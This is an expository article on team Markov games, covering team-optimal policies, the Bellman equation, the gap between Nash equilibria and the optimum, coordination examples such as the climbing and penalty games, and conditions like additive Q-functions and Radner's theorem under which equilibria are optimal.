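# Optimality guarantees for policies in team Markov games

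## What is a team Markov game, and what counts as an optimal policy?

A team Markov game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called agents, that all receive the same reward. At each step, the agents act at the same time, and the situation changes in response to their actions. Engineers apply the model to groups of robots, unmanned aircraft and communication networks. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, give the example of a surface fitted with tiny valves whose air jets steer a small object. An overhead camera tracks the object's position, and each valve has its own controller, which receives that position and sets only that valve.

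Agents in a team Markov game share a reward, so they have no conflict of interest. An optimal joint policy always exists, and a single controller in charge of all the agents could compute it by standard methods. The problem is harder for agents that choose or learn separately. Many of their learning methods are supported only by experiments, and several of those with proofs guarantee only a Nash equilibrium, which can be much worse than the optimal joint policy. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve the shared reward by changing only its own policy.

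Team Markov games descend from the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's games had two players with opposed interests, and every move carried some chance of ending play, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry. Fink later proved that a stationary equilibrium also exists in games with many players and arbitrary payoffs, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. In the 1950s, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory for groups whose members share a goal but not their information. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, gave the fully cooperative, fully observed case its name in computer science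 and asked how far planning and learning methods built for one agent carry over to several agents with the same utility function.

### States, actions and rewards

A finite team Markov game has $n$ agents and a finite set $S$ of states. Agent $i$ has a finite set $A_i$ of actions, and a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists one action for each agent. At every step, all agents see the current state $s$, and each chooses an action without seeing the others' current choices. The team then receives a reward with expected value $r(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. Only the expected reward must be the same for all agents. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, allow noise that gives agents different payoffs at a particular moment.

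The last part of the definition is a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. A reward received $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, which keeps the total finite over infinitely many steps. An undiscounted game that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$ has the same expected total, so the stopping probability in Shapley's model has the same effect as discounting.

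Suppose two agents push a crate along a corridor of three cells: start, middle and goal. Each agent pushes forward or back. When both push the same way, the crate moves one cell in that direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. When they push in opposite directions, it does not move. A wall behind the start cell keeps the crate from moving back any further. The team receives a reward of 1 when the crate enters the goal and 0 otherwise, and the crate never leaves the goal. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

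Team Markov games are also called stochastic teams, identical-interest Markov games and multi-agent Markov decision processes (multi-agent MDPs). Control theorists usually write the objective as a cost to minimise rather than a reward to maximise.

### Policies and their values

A joint policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, a probability distribution $\pi(a \mid s)$ over joint actions. It is stationary, meaning that the same rule applies at every step, and it is deterministic if it puts all the probability in each state on one joint action. A product policy is a joint policy in which the agents randomise independently of one another, given the state:

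$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\cdots\pi_n(a_n \mid s).$$

Agents that each toss a private coin follow a product policy. Agents that all act on one public coin generally do not.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted total from state $s$ under $\pi$, and the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total when the team plays $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

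$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

Evaluating a given policy only requires solving a linear system. If $r_\pi$ is the vector of expected one-step rewards under $\pi$ and $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities, then $V^\pi = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, so $V^\pi = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$. If the crate-pushers each toss a private fair coin at every step, the system has two unknowns, and the values are 0.581 from the middle cell and 0.373 from the start.

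A team-optimal policy is a joint policy whose value is the highest possible from every state. *Robust optimal policies for team Markov games* (Huang, Cao and Wang, 2021) uses the same definition. If no single policy were best from both the start cell and the middle, no team-optimal policy would exist. The definition also covers states that play never reaches. For example, if the crate begins in the middle and both agents push forward there, what they would do in the start cell has no effect on the total, but a team-optimal policy still has to get it right. A policy's optimality gap is the value of a team-optimal policy minus the policy's own value.

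A Nash equilibrium is a product policy that no single agent can improve, from any state, by changing only its own policy. Control theorists call such a policy person-by-person optimal. The Nash gap is the most that any one agent could gain by such a change, and it is zero exactly when the policy is an equilibrium. When the other agents' policies are fixed, they become part of the environment and the remaining agent faces a one-agent decision problem, so, as Yongacoglu and colleagues note, it always has a deterministic best reply. A team-optimal product policy is an equilibrium because a change by one agent produces another joint policy, and no joint policy is better, but an equilibrium need not be team-optimal.

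### One controller in place of many

If a central controller sees the state and chooses every agent's action, a team Markov game becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of one agent acting over time. The MDP has the same states, transitions, rewards and discount as the game, and its actions are the joint actions in $A_1 \times \cdots \times A_n$. In *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and Parr start from this view of the whole system as one large MDP. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that single-agent learning algorithms keep their guarantees when they run over joint actions.

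In the crate example, a sensible controller never sets the agents against each other, so it faces the same problem as one person walking down a slippery corridor. Garrido-Merchán (2026) solves that one-person problem with the same numbers in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, and the best values are 0.976 from the middle and 0.857 from the start. The coin-tossing policy therefore has optimality gaps of about 0.39 from the middle and 0.48 from the start.

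The best values in any MDP satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, here written for joint actions:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

The value of a state, $V^*$, is the best achievable sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. This defines $V^*$ in terms of itself, so we must prove that a solution exists, that it is unique, and that it equals the best value any policy can achieve. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* gives a short proof that applies unchanged to teams.

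Write $T$ for the operation on the right-hand side: it takes any guess $V$ at the values and returns a new guess $TV$. Raising $V$ in some states never lowers $TV$ anywhere. Adding a constant $c$ to $V$ in all states adds exactly $\gamma c$ to $TV$, because the constant arrives one step late. Now take two guesses $V$ and $W$ and let $c$ be the largest difference between them in any state, so that $W - c \le V \le W + c$. Apply $T$ throughout:

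$$TW-\gamma c \;\le\; TV \;\le\; TW+\gamma c.$$

The two new guesses differ by at most $\gamma c$, so the update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most a fixed factor below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, $V^*$, and repeating the update from any starting guess converges to it. In the crate game, starting from zero, the first three rounds give 0.8, 0.944 and 0.970 for the middle cell and 0, 0.576 and 0.783 for the start. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds are enough to cut any initial error to a hundredth of its size.

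It remains to connect $V^*$ with policies. In each state pick a joint action that attains the maximum, and call the resulting deterministic policy $\pi^*$. For any way of acting whatever, the Bellman equation implies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})\,\big|\,\text{history up to } s_t\big]\;\le\; V^*(s_t),$$

with equality under $\pi^*$. Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add over the first $k$ steps. The intermediate values cancel in pairs, and the expected discounted reward over those steps is at most $V^*(s_0)$ minus $\gamma^k$ times the expected value of $V^*(s_k)$. The second term vanishes as $k$ grows. So no way of acting earns more than $V^*(s_0)$, and $\pi^*$ earns exactly that, from every state at once.

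Every finite team Markov game with discounting has a deterministic stationary team-optimal policy. This is a theorem of David Blackwell's, applied to joint actions. Agents cannot beat $\pi^*$ even if they remember the whole history, coordinate through public coin tosses, or do both. Randomising does not help because an average of values over joint actions is never higher than the largest of those values.

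The proof uses the common reward only when it takes the maximum. If the agents had separate rewards, they would have no single quantity to maximise, and a general Markov game may have no deterministic equilibrium, let alone a policy that is best for every agent.

### Acting separately costs nothing

A deterministic joint policy assigns one joint action $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ to each state, so each agent $i$ can play $a_i$ without communicating with the others. Every deterministic joint policy is therefore a product policy, and since one of them is team-optimal, agents that act separately can match the central controller. *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2023) states this in game-theoretic terms, noting that a stochastic team always has a stationary equilibrium that attains the global maximum. The argument requires every agent to see the same state, since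 each uses it to look up its action in the shared policy.

The two-action coordination game is about the smallest nontrivial example of a team Markov game. It has one state and two agents, and both agents receive the payoff for the pair of actions they choose.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 plays a | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | 0 | 1 |

If the game is played only once ($\gamma = 0$), the team-optimal policy is (a, a), worth 2. Tossing a public coin to choose between (a, a) and (b, b) yields 1.5, while private fair coins yield 0.75 because the agents mismatch half the time. Correlation therefore helps a team that randomises, but it can't improve on (a, a). The pair (b, b) is also an equilibrium, with a Nash gap of 0 and an optimality gap of 1.

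Some optimal joint policies cannot be split into one policy per agent. If the payoff of (b, b) is raised to 2, the public coin also becomes optimal, but it is not a product policy, and agents who imitate it with private coins earn 1 on average. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that treating the game as a single MDP preserves the optimal value, but an arbitrary optimal policy of that MDP need not factor into one policy per agent. Choosing a deterministic optimal policy solves this problem, provided all the agents choose the same one.

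### The state game

The Bellman equation also splits the long-run problem into one-shot games, one for each state. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of playing joint action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterward. Wang and Sandholm define the state game at $s$ as the one-shot game in which every agent receives $Q^*(s,a)$ when the team plays $a$. The payoffs in the crate example are as follows.

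| Joint action | State game at the start cell | State game at the middle cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both push forward | 0.857 | 0.976 |
| One forward, one back | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Both push back | 0.771 | 0.792 |

These numbers measure the effect of a single step. If both agents push back in the start cell once and then play well, the team earns only 0.086 less, whereas a team that always pushes back there earns nothing.

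A deterministic policy is team-optimal exactly when it selects a joint action with the highest value in every state game. Agents can therefore agree on a joint action separately in each state, because how they break a tie in one state does not constrain their choice in another. Boutilier used the same decomposition so that agents could learn or impose coordination in each state.

Wang and Sandholm define equilibrium using $Q^*$, so a policy is an equilibrium if it selects an equilibrium of every state game. The usual definition compares the values that the policies actually produce. The two definitions agree on team-optimal policies but can disagree on others. Suppose an agent can either stop for a sure payoff of 1.5 or lead the team into the coordination game above, with no discounting for that step. If the team plays (b, b) there, entering the game yields 1, so the agent would do better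 to stop. But $Q^*$ is calculated as if the team will play (a, a), which makes entering worth 2, so it appears better than stopping.

The optimum can still be hard to reach. The number of joint actions available to the controller grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions in every state. Agents who know $Q^*$ perfectly can also fail to coordinate when several joint actions are optimal. Wang and Sandholm give a one-shot game for three agents with three actions each. The team earns 10 if all three choose the same action, 5 if all three choose differently, and loses 20 otherwise. Every action belongs to some optimal joint action, so $Q^*$ alone gives an agent no reason to prefer one action over another. If each agent picks uniformly at random, the team loses 11.1 on average.

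When the agents know the game, a convention settles which optimal joint action they play. Boutilier proposed that they rank agents and actions in a fixed order and take the first optimal joint action in that order, which requires no communication during play. The scheme depends on all the agents recognising the same ties. Wang and Sandholm point out that agents who have to estimate $Q^*$ from payoffs with independent noise may never see a tie. One agent's estimates may put one joint action slightly ahead while another's favour a different one, so each agent plays its part of a different joint action.

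## How far can an equilibrium fall short of the optimum?

Every team-optimal product policy is a Nash equilibrium, because a change by one agent cannot lift the team above $V^*$. The same fact limits what one agent can gain by leaving any other product policy $\pi$. If agent $i$ switches to $\pi_i'$ while the others keep their own policies, written $\pi_{-i}$, then in every state $s$

$$V^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\;\le\;V^*(s)-V^{\pi}(s).$$

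So if a policy is within 0.1 of the optimum in every state, no agent can gain more than 0.1 by changing only its own policy. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) states the same result for joint policies in which the agents' actions are correlated. The argument doesn't depend on what the agents observe, and *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* reaches the same conclusion for common-payoff games in which agents observe different things.

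The converse fails in the two-action coordination game, where (b, b) is an equilibrium worth 1 although (a, a) is worth 2. The game also has a worse equilibrium, in which each agent plays a with probability 1/3. Against such a partner, the expected payoff is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for a and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for b, so neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The optimality gap is 2 − 2/3 = 4/3.

### Changing one action or all of them

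The state games of the previous section used $Q^*$, which assumes optimal play from the next step on. To test a particular policy $\pi$, we can fill in the same tables with its own Q-values, $Q^\pi$, as Donmez and colleagues do. The policy is team-optimal exactly when no joint action improves on it in any state:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)\le V^\pi(s)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every joint action } a.$$

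A joint policy $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no agent can raise the expected value of $Q^\pi$ in any state by changing its own action while the others follow $\pi$.

Both tests follow from the Bellman equation. $V^\pi(s)$ is an average of the values $Q^\pi(s,a)$, so if none of them exceeds $V^\pi(s)$, the largest must equal it. $V^\pi$ then solves the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is $V^*$. For the equilibrium test, the same reasoning applies to the one-agent decision problem each agent faces when the others' policies are fixed. Conversely, if some action improves on $\pi$ in a state, always taking that action there raises the value.

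With ten agents and five actions each, a deterministic policy is an equilibrium if none of 40 alternatives in each state is better, but to be optimal it must be at least as good as all 9,765,624 alternatives in each state.

If the two agents pushing a crate along the corridor both always push back, they earn nothing. This policy has the following Q-values.

| Joint action | Start cell | Middle cell |
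| --- | --- | --- |
| Both push forward | 0 | 0.8 |
| One forward, one back | 0 | 0 |
| Both push back | 0 | 0 |

If only one agent pushes forward, the crate stays still, so the policy is an equilibrium. The only improvement in the table requires both agents to change their actions in the middle cell. Changing both actions in the start cell gains nothing at first, because the team would drag the crate back from the middle. Once the agents have changed their actions in the middle cell, pushing forward together from the start is worth 0.70.

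### Groups that change together

*Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) defines a $k$-strong Nash equilibrium as a joint action that no group of up to $k$ agents can improve by changing their actions together. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in deterministic actions when $k=1$ and the global optimum when $k=n$. Increasing $k$ can remove equilibria but never add them. The same idea appears in distributed constraint optimisation, where agents assign values to variables linked by shared costs or rewards. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) defines a solution as $k$-optimal if no change to $k$ or fewer variables improves it.

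Suppose ten agents each choose a or b. The team earns 100 if all choose a, 1 if all choose b, and 0 otherwise.

| Largest group that can change together | Worst joint action that is stable | Team payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 agents | Five play a, five play b | 0 |
| 5 to 9 agents | All play b | 1 |
| 10 agents | All play a | 100 |

When the agents split evenly, a group of four cannot get all ten to play the same action, so the team stays at 0, but a group of five can. Once all ten play b, any group of up to nine that switches leaves at least one agent playing b, and the payoff falls from 1 to 0. Of the 1,023 other joint actions, 1,022 have payoff 0. Ferguson and colleagues measure such losses by the $k$-strong price of anarchy, which is the payoff of the worst $k$-strong equilibrium divided by the optimum. Here it is 0 for groups of up to four, 1/100 for groups of five to nine, and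 1 for the full team.

In a team, the optimum is a $k$-strong equilibrium for every $k$, so such an equilibrium always exists. This is not guaranteed when players have different payoffs. Robert Aumann introduced strong equilibrium in 1959 as an outcome from which no coalition can deviate and make every member strictly better off. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) notes that general games may have no strong equilibrium, and instead minimises the average gain available to coalitions.

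Even the outcome with the highest total payoff may be unstable if players can deviate together. In Max-k-Cut games, each player picks one of k colours for a node of a graph and earns a point for every neighbour with a different colour. No single player can gain by changing colour in an optimal colouring, but *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (2026) proves that for any k of three or more, some graph has an optimal colouring in which every member of a coalition can gain by changing colours together.

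A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint policy, possibly using a public coin, that no agent can improve by committing in advance to its own policy that ignores the coin. This condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium, and every team-optimal joint policy satisfies it. Learning theorists care about it because no-regret learning, a family of simple adaptive rules, leads to it in one-shot games (D'Andrea and Light, 2026, *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

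A coarse correlated equilibrium can be worse than every Nash equilibrium. Suppose two agents each pick red or blue and also decide whether to press a button. The team earns 1 if the colours match, plus 0.4 for each button pressed. If a public coin chooses the colour for both agents and neither presses its button, the team earns 1. If one agent ignores the coin and presses its button, the colours match half the time and the team earns 0.9 on average. This is less than the team earns when both agents follow the coin and don't press, so the original arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In any Nash equilibrium both agents press their buttons, because pressing always adds 0.4, and the team earns at least 1.3, compared with an optimum of 1.8.

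Correlation doesn't always add new equilibrium behaviour. D'Andrea and Light give a two-state game, in which each player bears its own cost of investing, where stationary coarse correlated equilibria permit exactly the same investment probabilities as Nash equilibria.

### A gap without a bound

Yongacoglu and colleagues show with a repeated two-agent game how poor an equilibrium can be. At every step the agents choose 1 or 2. The team pays a cost of $c>0$ if both choose 1, pays $c+1$ if they choose differently, and gains $c$ if both choose 2. Always choosing 1 is an equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone raises the cost by 1. Always choosing 2 is team-optimal. The two policies differ by $2c$ at every step, so the optimality gap is

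$$2c+\gamma\,2c+\gamma^2\,2c+\cdots=\frac{2c}{1-\gamma},$$

or $2a/(1-\beta)$ in their notation. With $c=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$ it is 200, and it grows without limit as $c$ does.

The gap stays large even if we account for the growth in payoffs by rescaling the costs so that every step costs between 0 and 1. No policy can then have a gap above $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in this case. The poor equilibrium costs $2c/(2c+1)$ per step and the optimum costs 0, so at $c=10$ the gap is 9.52. The agents have only a small incentive to stay at this equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone adds just 0.048 to the cost on the new scale.

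The size of the gap can vary independently of the players' incentive to stay at the poor equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán proves that the gap is unbounded, using a game in which the team receives 0 at the poor equilibrium, $K$ at the good one and $-P$ for a mismatch. $K$ can be arbitrarily large while $P$, the loss from deviating alone from the poor equilibrium, is tiny. A guarantee that an algorithm reaches some equilibrium therefore gives no useful lower bound on its performance unless the game's structure rules out poor equilibria.

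### The climbing and penalty games

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives the standard examples of how the risk of miscoordination keeps a team at a poor equilibrium. In the climbing game, two agents each choose among three actions and receive the following payoffs.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
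| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The optimum is (a, a), worth 11, and (b, b) is an equilibrium worth 7. If one agent alone switches from b to a, the payoff falls by 37. Suppose both agents are at (b, b) and agent 1 assigns probability $p$ to its partner moving to a and $1-p$ to its partner staying at b. Playing a is then worth $41p-30$, while c guarantees 0, so a is agent 1's best choice only if $p$ is above about 73%. For agent 2, the threshold is about 77%, because its action c earns 6 if agent 1 stays at b.

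An agent that doesn't know what its partner will do fares worse. If the partner is equally likely to choose any action, a earns −6.33 on average for either agent, while c earns 1.67 for agent 1 and 3.67 for agent 2, so both have reason to start with c. From (c, c), worth 5, agent 1 can raise the payoff to 6 by moving to b. Agent 2 can then raise it to 7 by also moving to b, which leaves them at the suboptimal equilibrium (b, b). Claus and Boutilier's simulated learners followed this path.

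The penalty game has two optimal joint actions and a variable penalty $P\ge 0$ for mixing them up.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 plays a | 10 | 0 | −P |
| Agent 1 plays b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays c | −P | 0 | 10 |

The pair (b, b) is an equilibrium with an optimality gap of 8 for any penalty $P$. If one agent deviates alone, the payoff falls by only 2. The penalty matters when both deviate. If each independently picks a or c with equal probability, their expected payoff is $(10-P)/2$, which is −45 when $P=100$. They would then do better to stay at (b, b), even though both know the whole payoff table and want to reach 10.

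*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) attributes the difficulty to the higher average reward of the safe action, b, but b has the higher average only when the penalty $P$ is above 8. Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, b earns 2/3 on average, and a or c earns $(10-P)/3$. When $P$ is below 8, a and c have the higher average, and the agents' remaining problem is to pick the same one. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) varies the difficulty by using penalties from 0 to 100.

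Garrido-Merchán describes the trouble in such games as a conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance, but the two-action game in the paper's own proof has no such conflict. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one with the highest payoff. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one an agent would aim for if it thought its partner equally likely to play either action. In the proof's game, an agent with that belief expects $(K-P)/2$ from the good action and $-P/2$ from the poor one, so the good action is better however large the penalty is. An agent will keep to the poor action only if it is fairly sure that the other will do the same. In the climbing game, by contrast, agents that are unsure of each other do have a reason to avoid the optimum, because the third action is a safe alternative.

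### Optimal halves that do not fit together

Two agents can fail together when they follow their parts of different team-optimal policies. In the penalty game, an agent from a team that settled on (a, a) and one from a team that settled on (c, c) earn $-P$ together. Garrido-Merchán gives a milder example, in which two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run ends with both agents always sending 0, and another with both always sending 1. Each team scores 1, but an agent from the first team paired with one from the second scores 0.

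Averaging scores across many runs would not reveal the problem, since each run scores perfectly on its own. Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring cross-play, the return when agents from independently trained runs play together.

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, don't have this difficulty, because either player's half of one equilibrium forms an equilibrium with the other player's half of any other. In a team game, halves of different optimal policies are guaranteed to form an optimal policy only if, in every state, every combination of the individual actions that appear in optimal joint actions is also optimal. A state with a single optimal joint action meets this condition, but a state where (a, a) and (c, c) are optimal and (a, c) is not fails it. Each state that fails is another chance for a mismatch. If a game has ten such states and each training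 run chooses between the two optimal joint actions in each by a fair coin toss, two runs agree in all ten with probability 1/1,024.

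## In which games is every equilibrium optimal or close to it?

The coordination, climbing and penalty games have poor equilibria because the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. Limiting that dependence bounds how bad a game's equilibria can be, and removing it makes them all optimal.

### When the Q-function is a sum

Suppose that the Q-function of a policy $\pi$ splits into one term per agent:

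$$Q^\pi(s,a)=Q_1(s,a_1)+Q_2(s,a_2)+\cdots+Q_n(s,a_n).$$

An agent that changes its action in state $s$ changes only its own term, so in an equilibrium each agent plays only actions that maximise that term. The team then gets the sum of these maxima, which no joint action can exceed, so $V^\pi(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)$ in every state and $\pi$ is team-optimal. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) derives this result as a special case of a theorem about agents that choose in sequence. The result does not extend to terms that depend on pairs of agents, which coordination graphs represent. In a three-agent game that Ding and colleagues build from two pairwise payoffs, one equilibrium has value 1.2 and the optimum has value 2.

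The Q-function depends on the policy, so nobody can inspect it before learning starts. Ding and colleagues give a condition on the model itself, and its one-agent version requires both the reward and the transition probabilities to be sums:

$$r(s,a)=\sum_i r_i(s,a_i),\qquad p(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_i p_i(s'\mid s,a_i).$$

Then $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ is a sum of one-agent terms for any $V$, including the value function of any policy. Their condition generalises the "decomposable games" in *Understanding Value Decomposition Algorithms in Deep Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dou, Kuba and Yang, 2022). *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced value-decomposition networks, which fit a Q-function of this form whether or not the game has one.

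Anyone who has the model can check both sums in advance by testing whether, in each state, an agent's action changes the reward and the next-state probabilities by the same amount whatever the others do. The coordination game fails this test because an agent that switches from b to a gains 2 when its partner plays a but loses 1 when its partner plays b.

The condition on transitions is strict. In effect, at most one agent is chosen at random at each step, with probabilities that don't depend on the actions, and only that agent's action affects the next state. A server that handles one randomly chosen agent's request per step would satisfy the condition. So would sensors that watch separate areas and don't influence how their targets move, since no action affects the next state.

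Additive rewards are a much more common assumption. *Locality Matters* (2021) assumes that each agent's share of the reward depends only on its own local state and action. But an agent's share of the future reward can still depend on everyone's actions, which is enough to create a poor equilibrium, even if each agent controls only its own state.

Suppose two agents each work or rest at every step, and the team earns 1 for each agent that works. The state records what each agent did last. Both agents follow the same rule: work if their last actions matched, and rest if they didn't. With $\gamma=0.9$, this policy is worth 20 after a match, because both agents work forever, and 18 after a mismatch, because they rest once first. An agent that works alone after a mismatch earns 1 but causes another mismatch, for a total of $1+0.9\times 18=17.2$. An agent that rests alone after a match also gets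 17.2. The policy is therefore an equilibrium, but it is suboptimal after a mismatch, since always working is worth 20 from every state.

In this game, $Q^*$ is a sum of one-agent terms, but $Q^\pi$ is not, because each agent's later behaviour depends on what the other did. So an additive $Q^*$ does not guarantee that equilibria are optimal. If each agent instead reacts only to its own last action, $Q^\pi$ is also a sum of one-agent terms, and every equilibrium is optimal.

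The guarantee weakens gradually when the sum is only approximate. Suppose $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is within $\delta$ of a sum of one-agent terms for every joint action. In an equilibrium, no agent can then raise its own term by more than $2\delta$. Adding up over the agents, and allowing for the error in the sum itself, no joint action improves on $V^\pi(s)$ by more than $2(n+1)\delta$. The optimality gap is therefore at most

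$$\frac{2(n+1)\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With ten agents, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 2.2. Total values can reach 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound allows a sizeable loss even when interactions are small.

### Radner's theorem

If actions are continuous, agents can interact strongly and still have no poor equilibria. In a static team, each agent $i$ observes a random signal $y_i$, then chooses a real vector $u_i$ once, and no agent's choice affects another's signal. Radner proved in 1962 that, under technical conditions, every person-by-person optimal policy is team-optimal if the payoff $f$ is smooth and jointly concave in all the agents' choices. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) notes that one of Radner's conditions rules out some applications, and that Krainak and colleagues later relaxed it.

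The proof needs only the fact that a concave function lies below its tangent plane. If $u^*$ denotes the choices under a person-by-person optimal policy and $u$ those under any other policy, then

$$f(u)\;\le\; f(u^*)+\sum_i \nabla_i f(u^*)\cdot(u_i-u_i^*).$$

Agent $i$ cannot improve alone, so the expected value of $\nabla_i f(u^*)$ given its signal is zero. The change $u_i-u_i^*$ depends only on that signal, so every term of the sum has expected value zero, and the other policy's expected payoff is no higher. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) gives the version for costs, with conditions under which these expectations exist.

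For example, suppose two generators supply $u_1$ and $u_2$ towards a known demand $d$, and the team minimizes $(u_1+u_2-d)^2+u_1^2+u_2^2$. Each generator's best reply is to supply half of the demand the other leaves unmet. The only equilibrium is for each to supply $d/3$, which is also the joint minimum.

A concave team payoff guarantees that every equilibrium is optimal only if the payoff is also smooth. If two workers each choose an effort between 0 and 1 and the team earns the smaller of the two, the payoff is jointly concave but has a kink wherever the efforts are equal. Any pair of equal efforts is then an equilibrium, including the one where both efforts are zero and the team earns nothing.

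Finite games acquire continuous variables when agents randomise, so one might hope to apply the theorem to their action probabilities. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two agents play a in the coordination game. The expected payoff is

$$2pq+(1-p)(1-q)=3pq-p-q+1.$$

This is linear in $p$ and $q$ separately, but not jointly concave. When $p=q$, the payoff is $3p^2-2p+1$, which is convex and has its minimum at $p=1/3$. That minimum is the mixed equilibrium worth 2/3, and raising both $p$ and $q$ or lowering both improves the payoff.

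The same problem arises in every finite one-shot game where agents interact. The expected payoff is linear in each agent's own probabilities, so any curvature comes from two or more agents changing together. If the payoff curves downward when two agents change their probabilities in certain directions, it curves upward by the same amount when one of them reverses direction. A jointly concave payoff therefore has no curvature and must be a sum of one-agent terms. The argument also applies to each state game of a Markov game, so when actions are finite, Radner's condition covers no games that additivity doesn't already cover.

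The payoff is linear, and therefore concave, if the team chooses probabilities for joint actions directly. But product policies do not form a convex set. For example, the midpoint between (a, a) and (b, b) plays each pair with probability one half, which independent agents cannot do without a public coin flip. Yüksel and Saldi show that this lack of convexity holds for teams in general, including static ones.

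Radner's condition is easy to check for a static team with a quadratic cost, since convexity depends only on the matrix of coefficients. Sharing a load among generators is a plausible application. The condition is harder to check for dynamic teams, because one agent's action can change what another observes. The theorem still extends to some linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, as *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit* (2019) explains. In these systems, an agent whose observations depend on another's action must also know what the other agent knew when it acted. For other dynamic teams, Yüksel and Saldi say convexity is difficult to establish in general.

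### The price of anarchy and smoothness

Many games with suboptimal equilibria still limit how bad those equilibria can be. For agents that change policy one at a time, the previous section's price of anarchy is the worst equilibrium's share of the optimum, which is meaningful only if values are non-negative. The usual way to bound it is a condition called smoothness, which has nothing to do with differentiability. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, extend it from one-shot games to Markov games. When all agents share a reward, a game is $(\alpha,\beta)$-smooth if, for any product policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and every state,

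$$\frac1n\sum_{i}V^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s)\;\ge\;\alpha V^{\pi'}(s)-\beta V^{\pi}(s).$$

On the left, each agent in turn switches to its part of $\pi'$ while the others stay with $\pi$, and the team averages the results. If $\pi$ is an equilibrium, none of these switches raises the value, so the left side is at most $V^\pi(s)$. Taking a team-optimal policy as $\pi'$ gives $V^\pi\ge\alpha V^*-\beta V^\pi$, and therefore

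$$V^\pi(s)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1+\beta}\,V^*(s).$$

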